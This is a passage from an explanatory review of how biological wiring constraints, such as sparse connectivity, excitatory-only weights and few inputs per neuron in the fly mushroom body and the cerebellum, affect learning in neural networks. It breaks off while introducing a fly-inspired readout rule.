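# Do biological wiring constraints help or hurt learning in neural networks?

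## What the biological constraints are and how learning performance is measured

An artificial neural network is a mathematical model, loosely based on the brain, that learns a task from examples. Image classifiers and chatbots both run on such networks. A real neuron connects to few of the cells around it, and most of its connections are short. It either excites or inhibits the cells it contacts, and its connections can change only in response to local signals. A standard artificial network has none of these limits. Neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers have added them back, one or several at a time, some to understand the brain and others in the hope of making learning better or more efficient. The results have been mixed, partly because experimenters measured different things and compared against different unconstrained networks.

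### How an ordinary network learns

A neuron in one of these networks multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds the products and passes the sum through an activation function f, so its output is y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …). Each weight represents a synapse, the contact between two real neurons. A positive weight excites the receiving neuron and a negative one inhibits it. One common activation function, the ReLU, turns any negative sum into zero and leaves a positive sum unchanged. The older sigmoid function maps every sum to a value between 0 and 1.

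A layer is a group of neurons that process the same inputs in parallel. In a dense layer, every neuron receives every input. A feedforward network passes signals one way, from each layer to the next. A recurrent network also has connections among neurons in the same layer, so activity at one moment influences activity at the next.

Training usually starts from random weights and improves them by backpropagation, which Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* divides into two passes. In the forward pass, the network makes predictions for a batch of examples, and the training program computes the loss, a number that grows as the predictions move away from the correct answers. In the backward pass, the program calculates how the loss would change with a small change in each weight in every layer, then shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. An epoch means going once through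 all the training examples. With 1,000 examples in batches of 50, an epoch takes 20 updates.

A network can score perfectly on its training examples by memorising them, so experimenters report its accuracy on a test set that it never trains on. Two small benchmarks are very common in this field. MNIST has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. Each also has 10,000 test images.

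### The constraints

Sparse connectivity means that only a small fraction of the possible connections exist. Connection density is that fraction, so it is 1 for a dense network and 0.1 for a network with a tenth of the possible connections. In-degree (K) is the number of inputs a neuron receives. It is very low in granule cells, the tiny and very numerous neurons of the cerebellum. *Structured sampling of molecularly classified mossy fiber inputs by cerebellar granule cells* (Han, Meral and Lichtman, 2026) reports that 53 granule cells traced in electron-microscope images of a mouse cerebellum contacted an average of 4.00 input terminals each, with a standard deviation of 0.65.

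Connection rates are harder to establish in the cortex, where estimates differ, but all those given here are far below 100%. A common figure, repeated in the introduction to *Sparse connectivity enables efficient information processing in cortex-like artificial neural networks* (2025), is that fewer than 1% of cortical neurons with overlapping branches connect. It goes back to Udvary, Harth and colleagues (2022), who built a statistical model of the region of rat cortex that handles whisker touch in *The impact of neuron morphology on cortical network architecture*. They divided the modelled tissue into small cubes and looked at every pair of an axon (a neuron's output branch) and a dendrite (an input branch) that both entered the same cube. In 99.6% of the pairs, the two branches did not connect in that cube. Two neurons typically overlap in several cubes, so the chance that they connect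 somewhere is higher. In *Spatial continuity of neurons explains non-random network architecture*, Reimann, Egas Santander and colleagues (2026) give a rate of 6.5% for one type of neuron in layer 5 of mouse visual cortex, based on an electron-microscope reconstruction. They point out that an earlier study of the same kind of cell found no connections.

Sparse activity means that only a small fraction of neurons respond to any one input. It differs from sparse connectivity, and even a densely connected network can have it, since a ReLU neuron outputs zero when its summed input is negative. Kenyon cells, the main neurons of the brain region where fruit flies learn about smells, have sparse activity. According to *Effects of stochastic coding on olfactory discrimination in flies and mice*, an odour evokes a consistent response in about 5% of these cells, and about 12% fire on any single trial.

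The spatial constraint favours short connections. In local cortical circuits, the chance that two neurons connect falls with distance, with a length constant of roughly 150–300 micrometres (*Connectivity concepts in neuronal network modeling*). If the decline is exponential, the chance drops to about 37% of its value over each such distance. Modellers represent this constraint by penalising wiring cost during training. Wiring cost is the total length of all connections, usually weighted by their strength or number. Brains do not simply minimise this cost. In primate cortex, where the largest possible separation is 69 mm, more than 10% of projections span over 40 mm (*Nonoptimal Component Placement, but Short Processing Paths, due to Long-Distance Projections*).

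In the simplified form of Dale's principle that modellers use, each neuron is either excitatory or inhibitory, so all its outgoing weights share one sign. Neurons in an ordinary artificial network have both positive and negative outgoing weights, and training can change the sign of any of them. In somatosensory cortex, which processes touch, about 11.5% of neurons are inhibitory.

The last constraint, locality, limits the information available for learning and has no corresponding anatomical count. A local learning rule changes a weight using only signals present at that connection, such as the activity of the sending and receiving neurons and perhaps a chemical signal that reaches many synapses at once. The simplest version strengthens a weight in proportion to the product of the two neurons' activities. Backpropagation is not local, because the right change to a weight in an early layer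 depends on the weights in all later layers, and there is no obvious way for that information to reach the synapse. Many brain-inspired models copy the brain's wiring but still train with backpropagation.

### What it could mean for a constraint to help

Researchers use at least five yardsticks, and a constraint can do well on one and badly on another.

- Final accuracy is the test accuracy that a network reaches once further training brings no more improvement.
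- Accuracy on a budget is the test accuracy after a fixed, small amount of training (often one epoch) or with few training examples. In *Sparse connectivity enables efficient information processing in cortex-like artificial neural networks*, large sparse recurrent networks were well ahead of dense ones on MNIST after one epoch and level with them after about 80.
- Compute and energy cover the number of multiplications, the memory, and the traffic between memory and processor. The traffic is the expensive part. Adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 20 femtojoules, and fetching them from memory can take about 64,000 times as much, by the estimate in *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*. Brains pay heavily for communication too: *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1* cites an estimate for human cortex of 35 times the energy of computation. A sparse network only saves this energy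 if the hardware really skips the missing connections. Storing them as zeros and multiplying by them saves nothing.
- Resistance to forgetting matters in continual learning, where a network learns tasks or classes one after another without access to the earlier data. New updates tend to overwrite the weights that older tasks depend on, so experimenters go back and test the older tasks.
- Robustness to damage is the accuracy that survives when experimenters silence some of the neurons or corrupt the input.

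### Equal neurons or equal weights

Each of these measurements needs a control network that matches the constrained network in stated respects but lacks the feature under test. Sparse connectivity has two obvious controls, which are very different networks. One example of a sparse layer has 1,000 neurons, 1,000 inputs and a connection density of 0.1.

| Layer | Neurons | Inputs per neuron | Weights |
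| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse, density 0.1 | 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 |
| Dense, equal neurons | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Dense, equal weights | 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 |

The sparse layer has a tenth as many adjustable weights as the dense layer of 1,000 neurons, so if it performs worse, the cause may just be that it has fewer weights. It has the same number of weights as the dense layer of 100 neurons but ten times as many neurons, so if it performs better, the extra neurons may be the cause. (In a recurrent layer, where the neurons connect to each other, the number of weights grows with the square of the number of neurons, so the equal-weight dense layer has about 316 neurons.) The equal-weight comparison also slightly understates the sparse layer's memory use, because a computer has to store each connection's position as well as its strength, unless the positions follow a regular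 pattern.

A third control keeps the density and shuffles the connections. It is the right control for testing a particular wiring diagram, such as one copied from an animal. If the shuffled network performs as well, the diagram's specific pattern of connections did not help.

### Why a constrained network can lose on training fit and still win

There is a simple argument that constraints can only hurt. A sparse network is a dense network with some weights fixed at zero, so a dense network with the same neurons can compute any function the sparse one can. The sparse network's best possible fit to the training data is therefore no better than the dense network's. The same goes for Dale's principle, which forbids some combinations of weight signs.

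The argument is correct, but it applies only when the two networks have the same number of neurons. When they have the same number of weights instead, neither network contains the other, because 100 dense neurons cannot in general reproduce 1,000 different sparse ones, and a neuron with 100 inputs cannot in general reproduce one with all 1,000. The argument also concerns the best possible fit to the training data, whereas the five yardsticks mostly concern test error after a given amount of training.

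Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, supply the standard way to separate these things. They start from the error of the best possible predictor and split whatever a trained model adds to it into three parts:

excess error = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error

Approximation error is the error that remains even if the network uses the best function it can represent. Estimation error comes from picking the function that performs best on a finite sample of data, which is rarely the best in general. Optimisation error comes from not reaching the function that performs best on the sample, because training is imperfect or time runs out.

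A wiring constraint can only raise the approximation error or leave it unchanged, but it can lower the estimation and optimization errors. For functions that are linear in their parameters, Bottou and Bousquet give an upper bound on the estimation error proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of parameters and n the number of examples. Using a tenth of the parameters or ten times the data shrinks that bound by a factor of about 3.2, so constraints should matter most when data are scarce. Real networks are not linear in their weights, so for them the formula indicates only the direction of the effect, not its size. Larger families of functions also take longer to compute with, so when time is limited, a smaller network can process more examples.

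A local learning rule, by contrast, does not change which functions the network can represent, so it can harm training fit only through optimisation, by failing to find good weights even though they exist.

*Gaussian Mean Field Regularizes by Limiting Learned Information* describes a network trained on only 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, with noise added to each weight to limit how much information it could hold. As the limit tightened, the network fit the training images worse and the test images better, until the two fits were equal. Beyond that point, the network could no longer predict well. A constraint can also help when the training signal is noisy. In *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits*, confining a recurrent network's learning to a few dimensions made almost no difference when the targets were clean. When the targets were noisy, the unconstrained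 network's error rose sharply, while the constrained network's error stayed lower.

Approximation error can also outweigh everything else. Some brain models fix the input weights of a layer at random values and train only the output weights. *Efficient probabilistic inference in generic neural networks trained with non-probabilistic feedback* found that such networks did substantially worse than fully trained ones with equal resources. It attributes the gap to a known scaling result. With n hidden neurons, the approximation error falls as 1/n if training can adjust those neurons, and as 1/n^(2/d) if it cannot, where d here is the number of dimensions of the problem. For a problem with 20 dimensions, a tenfold cut in error takes ten times as many adjustable neurons, or ten billion times as many fixed ones.

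The effect of a constraint also depends on whether it suits the data. In a convolutional network, the standard design for images, each neuron receives input from only a small patch of the image. *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data* (2019) reports that when the pixels were shuffled, so that neighbouring pixels were no longer related, the convolutional network's accuracy was lower than a dense network's throughout training.

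### Random images as a test of capacity

The ability to memorise training data does not seem to be enough to make a large network generalise badly. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard image networks on CIFAR-10 with random labels, and on images made of random pixels. The networks fitted the training data perfectly, and they must have memorised it because there was no pattern to learn. Yet networks of the same design do well on test images when trained with real labels.

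People cannot memorise 50,000 images of static, though. In *Adding biological constraints to deep neural networks reduces their capacity to learn*, Tsvetkov, Malhotra and colleagues (2020) asked whether biological limits would remove this ability from a network without harming its performance on natural images. They trained two small convolutional networks for 100 epochs on either CIFAR-10 or the same number of random images, whose pixel values had the same mean and spread. The limits they tried reduce how much information a layer can carry; none removes connections at random or restricts their signs. They added random noise to the output of every hidden neuron. They narrowed the first layer to a bottleneck, cutting its filters (small pattern detectors that scan the image) from 96 to 2 in one network and from 200 to 8 in the other. They also replaced ReLU with sigmoid units, whose output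 cannot exceed 1.

Neither the bottleneck nor sigmoid units alone stopped the networks from fitting the random images perfectly. As noise increased, accuracy on the random images fell to chance, which is 10% with ten classes, while accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped only slightly. Combining the bottleneck with a moderate amount of noise reduced learning of the random images more than the noise did by itself.

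Tsvetkov and colleagues tested whether internal noise limits a network's capacity or only interferes with noise-like images. They kept the noise high and trained the network on fewer classes, with fewer images in each. Accuracy on the random images rose steadily from chance as the network had less to learn, as expected if noise limits capacity.

In an earlier paper, *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit and colleagues (2017) found instead that internal noise was ineffective against memorisation. They also found that on MNIST a network needed more capacity to do its best on held-out data when some of the training examples were noise. They guessed that a network with more capacity can fit the noise examples without disturbing what it learns from the real ones. Tsvetkov and colleagues note that the earlier group used random labels, whereas they used random images, and that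 memorisation broke down in their own networks only at about twice the strongest noise the earlier group had tried. These differences are a plausible explanation for the conflicting results, but nobody had yet tested it by running the two set-ups side by side.

The constrained networks gained very little on the five measures. Tsvetkov and colleagues tested them on CIFAR-10 images with two kinds of added speckle. The network without internal noise did best among the ReLU networks. Internal noise improved the sigmoid networks a little, and adding the bottleneck improved them a little more. In a longer study, *The role of capacity constraints in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Tsvetkov, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) confirmed that people learn next to nothing from random patterns. They again found that internal noise was the only single constraint that brought the networks down to chance, and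 that the benefit on unfamiliar kinds of image was small.

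## Few random inputs per neuron: the fly mushroom body and the cerebellum

The theory of sparse connectivity is best developed for two very regular circuits. Fruit flies use the mushroom body to learn which smells predict food or danger, and vertebrates use the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, to adjust movement. Both circuits spread their inputs over a much larger layer of neurons, each of which receives only a handful of those inputs. Theorists have tried to explain why this number is so small, and their explanation depends on which connections in the circuit can change during learning.

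### The circuit

An odour activates receptor neurons in the fly's antennae. All receptor neurons of one type send their output to the same spot in the brain, so smell arrives over about 50 separate channels. In each half of the brain, roughly 150 projection neurons carry these channels to about 2,000 Kenyon cells in the mushroom body. *Presynaptic developmental plasticity allows robust sparse wiring of the Drosophila mushroom body* (Elkahlah, Rogow and colleagues, 2020) reports that each Kenyon cell has 3 to 10 claw-shaped input branches, five on average, and that each claw grips the terminal of one projection neuron. A later review, *Representation learning in cerebellum-like structures* (2025), reports about seven inputs per Kenyon cell in the adult fly. The typical number varies by Kenyon cell type, from about three to about seven.

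One large inhibitory neuron contacts every Kenyon cell and keeps their activity sparse. Output neurons, which steer the fly towards or away from a smell, receive input from the whole population of Kenyon cells. Dopamine neurons respond to reward or punishment, and their activity changes the connections from Kenyon cells to output neurons. As far as anyone knows, the connections into the Kenyon cells change little after development.

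The cerebellum has a similar layout. Mossy fibres carry signals from many parts of the brain and the spinal cord, granule cells form the large layer, and Golgi cells inhibit the granule cells. Purkinje cells read out the result. Each Purkinje cell also receives a separate input, the climbing fibre, which carries an error signal that changes the cell's connections. In the cat, about 7,000 mossy fibres and 200,000 granule cells lie upstream of a single Purkinje cell (Xie, Muscinelli and colleagues, 2023, *Task-dependent optimal representations for cerebellar learning*).

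David Marr and James Albus proposed around 1970 that this sparse expansion, a projection from few neurons to many in which each receiving neuron samples only a few inputs, makes similar patterns easier to tell apart. Two smells may activate mostly the same channels. But a Kenyon cell fires only when several of its own inputs are active together, so a small difference between the smells can activate quite different sets of Kenyon cells. The readout then has an easier job. (Engineers have since borrowed the scheme for classifiers that learn new classes without backpropagation.)

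### Counting the combinations

Litwin-Kumar, Harris and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Degrees of Synaptic Connectivity*, began by asking how many inputs each cell needs for no two cells to have the same set. Two cells with the same inputs respond identically, so one is redundant. If each of M cells receives input from K of N channels chosen at random, the chance that all M sets differ is about exp(−M²/2C), where C = N!/(K!(N−K)!) is the number of possible sets.

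The fly has N = 50 inputs and M = 2,000 cells. Six inputs per cell allow 15.9 million possible input sets, and the chance that all 2,000 cells have different sets is 88%. Seven inputs allow 99.9 million sets and raise the chance to 98%, so seven is the smallest number that keeps the chance of a duplicate below 5%. In the cerebellum, with 7,000 mossy fibres and 200,000 granule cells, three inputs per cell give a 70% chance of no duplicates and four give 99.98%. Seven and four are close to the anatomical counts.

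The match is less impressive than it looks. The argument gives only a lower limit, since 25 inputs would avoid duplicates even more reliably. It also depends on counting a single duplicate as a failure. With five inputs per Kenyon cell, the expected number of duplicate pairs among 2,000 cells is about one, and one redundant cell seems unlikely to hurt a fly. A better argument needs a reason why having more inputs would be worse.

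### The dimension of the representation

For this, Litwin-Kumar and colleagues used the dimension of a representation, a measure of how many independent directions a population's activity varies along. Record the activity of all the cells over many inputs and compute the covariance matrix, which holds the covariance of every pair of cells. Its eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances along the independent directions. Then

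dimension = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Fifty equal eigenvalues give a dimension of 50. If one direction has all the variance, the dimension is 1.

The input current of a cell is the sum of its inputs before the firing threshold applies. When the channels vary independently and all connections have the same strength, the dimension of the input currents is approximately

N / (1 + N/M + (K−1)²/N)

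The N/M term is small in a large expansion, 0.025 for the fly. The last term grows quickly with K, because two cells with K random inputs each share K²/N of them on average. For K = 7 the term is 36/50 = 0.72, and the dimension is 50/1.745, or about 29. For K = 25 it is 576/50 = 11.52, and the dimension falls to 50/12.545, or about 4. With such dense connections, each cell's current mostly follows the total input, so the 2,000 cells carry about as much independent variation as four independent cells would.

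| Inputs per cell (K) | Inputs two cells share, on average | Chance that all 2,000 cells differ | Dimension of input currents | Cells that 14,000 connections can supply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0% | 49 | 14,000 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0% | 45 | 4,667 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 39% | 37 | 2,800 |
| 7 | 1 | 98% | 29 | 2,000 |
| 10 | 2 | over 99.9% | 19 | 1,400 |
| 25 | 12.5 | over 99.9% | 4 | 560 |

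(The dimension column assumes 2,000 cells throughout.)

The penalty on dense wiring arises because the connections all have the same sign. Mossy fibres and olfactory projection neurons excite the cells they contact, so their outgoing weights are all positive, as Dale's principle requires. If a random half of the weights were negative, a shared input would push two cells apart as often as together, the last term would vanish, and the dimension would stay near 49 for any K. Inhibition can reduce much of the penalty by subtracting from every cell an amount proportional to the total input, which removes the shared part of the currents. This may be one benefit of the mushroom body's large inhibitory neuron.

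### Why one input is too few

Because Kenyon cells have a threshold, several inputs per cell can be better than one, although the formula alone favors one. With K = 1, the 2,000 Kenyon cells would be about 40 copies of each of the 50 channels, and no threshold shared by all the cells could raise the dimension of their output above 50. With several inputs, a cell that fires only when enough of them are active together responds to a combination of channels in a way that no weighted sum of the channels can reproduce, so the layer's output can have a higher dimension than its input.

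A larger K therefore helps by increasing mixing but hurts by increasing overlap. Litwin-Kumar and colleagues compared values of K with the total number of connections held fixed, so more inputs per cell meant fewer cells. For example, 14,000 connections can supply 2,000 cells with seven inputs each or 560 cells with 25. The dimension of the output peaked at an intermediate K, close to the anatomical values for both Kenyon cells and granule cells. The comparison would favour sparse wiring less if the number of connections were not limited.

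Granule cells have short dendrites and can reach only nearby mossy fibres, so neighbouring cells draw their inputs from the same small pool. When Litwin-Kumar and colleagues restricted sampling in this way, the estimated dimension of the granule cell layer fell by about half.

### From dimension to errors

A high dimension is useful only if the readout makes fewer mistakes because of it. The simplest readout is Hebbian, the usual name for the basic local learning rule. For each training odour it adds the pattern of Kenyon cell activity to its weights, with a plus sign for "good" odours and a minus sign for "bad" ones. When an odour comes back, its own stored pattern pushes the answer the right way, while the patterns of all the other odours add random interference. For P odours with random labels, the ratio of signal to noise is roughly

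SNR ≈ dimension × (1 − Δ)² / P

Δ measures how far the returning pattern has drifted from the stored one, from 0 for an exact repeat to 1 for an unrelated pattern. The error rate is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds √SNR. With 100 odours, exact repeats and a dimension of 100, the SNR is 1 and the readout misclassifies 16% of odours. Raising the dimension to 400 cuts the error to 2.3%, but at that dimension a Δ of 0.5 brings it back to 16%. So the layer must keep different odours apart without magnifying the noise in a single odour, and the need to limit noise tends to restrict how sparse its activity can usefully be.

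### When the input weights can learn

Up to this point the weights into the large layer have been random and fixed. When Litwin-Kumar and colleagues also trained these weights with supervised learning, the result reversed and dense wiring did better. Training the input weights helped only above about ten inputs per neuron. The likely reason is that a cell with four randomly chosen inputs has only four weights to adjust and cannot use a relevant input it does not receive, while a cell with hundreds of inputs can pick out the relevant ones.

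This gives a general rule that a neuron should have few inputs if their connections stay fixed and many if they learn from an error signal. The cerebellum seems to follow this rule. A granule cell has about four inputs, while a Purkinje cell, whose input connections learn, has up to 200,000.

Real tissue does not fit either half of the comparison exactly. *Random innervation of cerebellar Purkinje cells* points out that a considerable fraction of granule cell fibres pass within reach of a Purkinje cell without forming a synapse, which the standard theories ignore. The inputs to the large layer may not be entirely fixed either. *Representation learning in cerebellum-like structures* describes routes by which climbing fibres and neuromodulators could affect the granule cells and Kenyon cells, or the inhibitory cells around them. If such signals do train the large layer, the results of Litwin-Kumar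 and colleagues suggest that training the connections themselves adds little, because four or seven inputs per cell is below the range where it helped.

### Learning speed when inputs are correlated

The dimension formula assumes that input channels vary independently, but neighbouring mossy fibres often carry related signals. *Sparse synaptic connectivity is required for decorrelation and pattern separation* (Cayco-Gajic, Clopath and Silver, 2017) modelled a ball of cerebellar tissue 80 micrometres across, with about 180 mossy fibre terminals and 480 granule cells. Each granule cell received a set number of inputs from terminals about 15 micrometres away. Fibres were either on or off, and nearby fibres tended to switch on together. A perceptron, which is a simple linear classifier, then learned to sort the patterns into random classes from either the granule cell activity or the raw mossy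 fibre activity. The score was its learning speed from the granule cells divided by its speed from the raw input, so a score below 1 means that the granule cell layer slowed learning.

When the mossy fibres were active independently of one another, learning sped up most with about four inputs per granule cell. With more inputs, the granule cell layer helped over a narrower range of input activity, and with 16, learning could be slower than from the mossy fibres alone. The layer helped more when the fibres' activity was correlated. The best networks then had two to five inputs per cell and learned up to eight times faster than a classifier that read the mossy fibres directly, provided that many fibres were active. In a more realistic version with noisy spikes, learning was up to four times faster, and densely connected networks again did worse than the mossy fibres alone.

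Cayco-Gajic and colleagues then looked for the cause. Marr and Albus had credited both the expansion and the sparse activity of granule cells. Sparse activity could not explain the result, because networks with four inputs per granule cell were on average about as sparse as those with 16. The larger spread of activity patterns after expansion explained more of it, but overestimated how well dense networks would do because it left out correlation among the granule cells.

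They tested this by shuffling granule cell activity until its overall correlation matched that of the mossy fibres, while leaving each cell's average activity and variance unchanged. With shuffled activity, learning was fast however many inputs each granule cell had. Without the shuffle, correlations slowed learning by as much as 20-fold in some networks, but in sparse networks the threshold removed enough correlation to speed learning by up to fourfold. With full connectivity, every granule cell in this model would be identical and learning would be impossible, because all the connections are excitatory and equally strong. This would not hold for random weights of both signs.

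The classifier's task is also artificial. Random classes are a hard general test, as Cayco-Gajic and colleagues note, but a cerebellum does not face them when it corrects arm movements. The simulated network also had only 2.9 granule cells per mossy fibre terminal, the local ratio in the tissue, though varying the ratio gave qualitatively similar results.

### Smooth tasks need denser activity

Xie and colleagues considered what the circuit has to learn. Recordings had shown that many granule cells, sometimes more than half, were active during movement, which seemed to conflict with the Marr-Albus theory. In their model, a task depends on D variables, such as joint angles and speeds, and the mossy fibres carry random mixtures of them. A threshold sets the coding level, the average fraction of granule cells that are active. The readout weights come from a least-squares fit.

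When the task was to sort random patterns into two categories, the best coding level stayed below 10%, regardless of the number of patterns, the noise or the number of variables. Xie and colleagues then had the network learn a continuous output that changes gradually with the task variables. The more slowly the output changed, the higher the best coding level was. The difference was largest when there were few training examples.

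The kernel is the overlap between the activity patterns that two inputs evoke in the large layer. Dorrell and Latham (2026), in *Mapping Connectomic Structure to Function(s) in Cerebellar-like Networks using Kernel Regression*, explain its effect with a single training example. The smallest readout weights that give the right answer are proportional to the example's activity pattern. The network's answer to any new input is therefore the training label multiplied by the overlap between the two patterns. The more the patterns evoked by different inputs overlap, the more widely the network generalises.

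With more examples, learning can be analysed by splitting the target into components (eigenfunctions of the kernel), each with an eigenvalue λ that measures how strongly the network is biased towards learning it. Dorrell and Latham give the learnability of a component as λ/(λ + κ), where κ shrinks as the number of training examples grows, so a component is half learned when κ equals λ. Dense activity makes the patterns evoked by different inputs overlap more and gives relatively more weight to slowly varying components, which suits smooth movement. Sparse activity gives relatively more weight to rapidly varying components, which random categories require. This revises the account of Litwin-Kumar and colleagues, since higher-dimensional activity does not always improve learning.

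Xie and colleagues then simulated specific behaviours. The network that sorted odours did best at a coding level below 10%, while one that predicted where the hand of a two-jointed arm would be 0.2 seconds later did best at a much higher level. For the vestibulo-ocular reflex, which keeps the eyes steady when the head turns, a wide range of levels worked about equally well.

The best number of inputs per granule cell (K) hardly depended on the task. With 10,000 connections in total and three task variables, a small K gave the lowest error for targets of varying smoothness. In a separate comparison, 200,000 granule cells with four inputs each, drawn from 7,000 mossy fibres, did as well as the same number of cells connected to every fibre, with 800,000 connections instead of 1.4 billion. Sparse wiring therefore matched dense wiring when the number of neurons was equal and beat it when the number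 of weights was equal, which are the two standard controls.

Most of these targets depend on only three variables, which is probably why fixed random weights work well enough here. The number of fixed random neurons a network needs rises steeply with the number of dimensions of the problem.

The result depends on mixed inputs. When each mossy fibre carried a single task variable, sparse connectivity made performance much worse. Many pairs of granule cells then received the same variables, and adding mossy fibres did not help. A sparse layer therefore relies on earlier brain areas to mix the variables.

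### How random the real wiring is

All these calculations assume that each cell chooses its inputs at random. Electron microscopy can check this, and the results are mixed.

The olfactory Kenyon cells of the fly sample their input channels in a largely random way. *Diversity of visual inputs to Kenyon cells of the Drosophila mushroom body* reports the same for the Kenyon cells that handle vision, but the set of available inputs is not random. Of 7,851 neurons that carry visual signals to the central brain, only 469 supply the main visual Kenyon cells on the two sides, directly or through one intermediate neuron. Chance operates within a selected group. (Modellers have also copied the wiring of the whole fly brain into networks, which is a separate question.)

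There are weaker regularities too. Kenyon cells connect to some channels more often than to others, and certain channels form groups, so that a cell connected to one member is likely to connect to the rest. This pattern arises without neural activity, which suggests a genetic cause. To work out how it affects learning, Dorrell and Latham modelled each cell's input weights as random draws with a covariance between channels. If two channels have a covariance of 0.5 and each a variance of 1, the variance of the weights is 1.5 along the sum of the two channels and 0.5 along their difference. This makes labels that depend on the group's joint activity easier to learn, and labels that depend on which member is more active harder to learn. Connecting more often to one channel makes labels that depend on that channel easier to learn.

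These conclusions also held in a version with sparse connections in which only 10% of cells were active. The illustrated cases of both versions had three input channels, compared with the fly's 50, although the mathematics extends to more. Structured wiring changes which tasks the circuit does well on, but does not improve it on all of them. This agrees with earlier simulations by Zavitz and colleagues, in which networks with the observed wiring did better than random ones on some odour tasks and worse on others.

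In the cerebellum, the two electron-microscopy studies found opposite departures from chance. Nguyen and colleagues (2023) found that granule cells in the vermis, the midline strip, shared mossy fibres more often than random choice among nearby fibres would predict. In Crus I, a region of the hemisphere, Han and colleagues compared 53 granule cells with 1,000 simulated wirings in which each cell chose at random among the terminals within its reach. The real cells shared fewer inputs than the cells in any of the simulations. Using a marker for one molecular class of mossy fibre, they also found that 11 cells took far more inputs of that class than chance predicted, two took far fewer, and the other 40 showed no clear preference.

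Shared inputs lower the dimension of the granule cell layer, so the real layer should have a higher dimension than random wiring would give it if Han and colleagues are right, and a lower one if Nguyen and colleagues are. Both could be right, because the regions differ. Han and colleagues had a small volume, in which each mossy fibre terminal contacted only 1.28 of their cells on average. Xie and colleagues, who wrote before the Crus I analysis, judged that the dimension predicted from electron-microscope wiring differs only modestly from that of random wiring. For now, the random model is a fair approximation for learning theory, though not an accurate description of the tissue.

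### Other reasons for a small number of inputs

*Network structure within the cerebellar input layer enables lossless sparse encoding* offers another explanation for why granule cells have had about four dendrites since fish appeared. It found that a layer could best make its activity sparse without losing information when each neuron had few connections and a threshold that followed the overall activity.

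*Flexible neural connectivity under constraints on total connection strength* explains a neuron's number of inputs by how freely its weights can vary. If a neuron's K positive weights may add up to at most S, the volume of possible weight settings is Sᴷ/K!, which grows with K until K is about S and then shrinks because each weight has to be smaller. On this view, the number of inputs to a Kenyon cell mainly reflects a limit on total connection strength rather than the sampling of odours. The explanation makes most sense if those weights can take many values during life, whereas the dimension theory assumes fixed weights.

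Experiments on development don't decide between the two explanations, but they do constrain both. Elkahlah and colleagues changed the number of Kenyon cells in growing flies. In some flies they used a drug to kill some of the stem cells that produce Kenyon cells, and in others they made the stem cells multiply, which sometimes more than doubled the number of Kenyon cells. When Kenyon cells were scarce, one type of projection neuron that normally makes about ten terminals made about five. The number of claws on each remaining Kenyon cell did not change, and odour responses in the smaller mushroom bodies were still sparse. Each Kenyon cell therefore seems to set its own number of inputs, independently of how many others there are. This is roughly compatible with the counting argument, because cutting 2,000 cells to 500 lowers the predicted number of inputs only from seven to six, and doubling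 the 2,000 raises it to eight.

A mushroom body can also work with dense wiring, as in the locust, where each of about 50,000 Kenyon cells receives input from about half of the projection neurons. This makes the input sets of any two cells as different as possible, but the theory of a fixed connection budget does not predict such dense wiring. Locust odour responses unfold over time, and in simulations where timing carries information about the odour, dense connections separate odours better than sparse ones.

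### Tests in living animals

Most of the direct evidence concerns how sparse activity is, not how many inputs each neuron receives. Blocking the fly's large inhibitory neuron makes Kenyon cells respond to more odours and impairs odour discrimination. In mice, blocking inhibition from Golgi cells makes granule cell activity denser and makes the animals worse at learning to blink at a warning signal. Xie and colleagues cite both as cases in which sparse activity suits the task. Their theory also predicts that making granule cell activity sparser during smooth movement would impair learning.

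There is some evidence for the expansion itself. In mice, silencing the output of about 90% of granule cells impaired the consolidation of motor learning, which Cayco-Gajic and colleagues attribute to a smaller space of activity patterns. Dorrell and Latham cite genetic changes that made odours more or less separable in the fly mushroom body and made the flies correspondingly better or worse at telling them apart. Granule cells are tiny and tightly packed, so recordings from them took longer to obtain. The review *How does the cerebellum contribute to cognitive functions?* reports that an initial study found no sign of the predicted expansion, and that only very recent studies have found granule cell activity to be high-dimensional and sparse, with nonlinear mixing of several senses.

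Experimenters cannot yet change which inputs tend to go together on a Kenyon cell without also changing the number of inputs, so they cannot test Dorrell and Latham's predictions about grouped inputs in flies.

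## Fly-inspired classifiers that learn new classes without backpropagation

The mushroom body is simple enough to copy into software, and engineers have used its design of fixed random expansion, strong inhibition and a trainable readout for continual learning. They also test the wiring theory on real images by varying the number of inputs per unit and keeping the value that works best.

### Fly hashing

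*A neural algorithm for a fundamental computing problem* (Dasgupta, Stevens and Navlakha, 2017) describes an early fly-inspired program that did not learn. It applied the fly's circuit to similarity search, which means finding the items in a large collection that most resemble a given one. A standard method, locality-sensitive hashing, gives each item a short tag, so that similar items tend to get similar tags, and then compares the tags. Conventional versions compute each number in the tag as a randomly weighted sum of all the item's features. The fly version computes many more sums, each over a few randomly chosen features with equal weights, and keeps only the largest ones.

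In these tests, a sum over a few features took a twentieth of the arithmetic of a conventional sum, so the fly version could compute 20 times as many sums with the same amount of arithmetic. Dasgupta and colleagues compared the methods on three collections of 10,000 items, two of images and one of words. They scored each method by mean average precision, which is high when an item's true nearest neighbours come near the top of the method's list.

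Replacing the dense random weights with sparse equal ones, and changing nothing else, left precision almost the same. The improvement came from having more units and keeping the most active ones. On one image collection, tags made from the four most active units gave a precision of 32.4%, against 17.7% for four units picked at random. A still larger layer reached 44.8% on handwritten digits, against 16.0% for the conventional method, but it computed 7,840 sums, where a layer using as much arithmetic as the conventional method would have computed 80. Sparse connections therefore reduced the computation each extra unit needed but did not improve the tags themselves.

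### A readout that only adds

Shen, Dasgupta and Navlakha (2023), in *Reducing Catastrophic Forgetting With Associative Learning*, added a readout that learns. Their FlyModel has one output unit per class. When an example of class j arrives, the weight from each active unit i in the large layer to output j grows:

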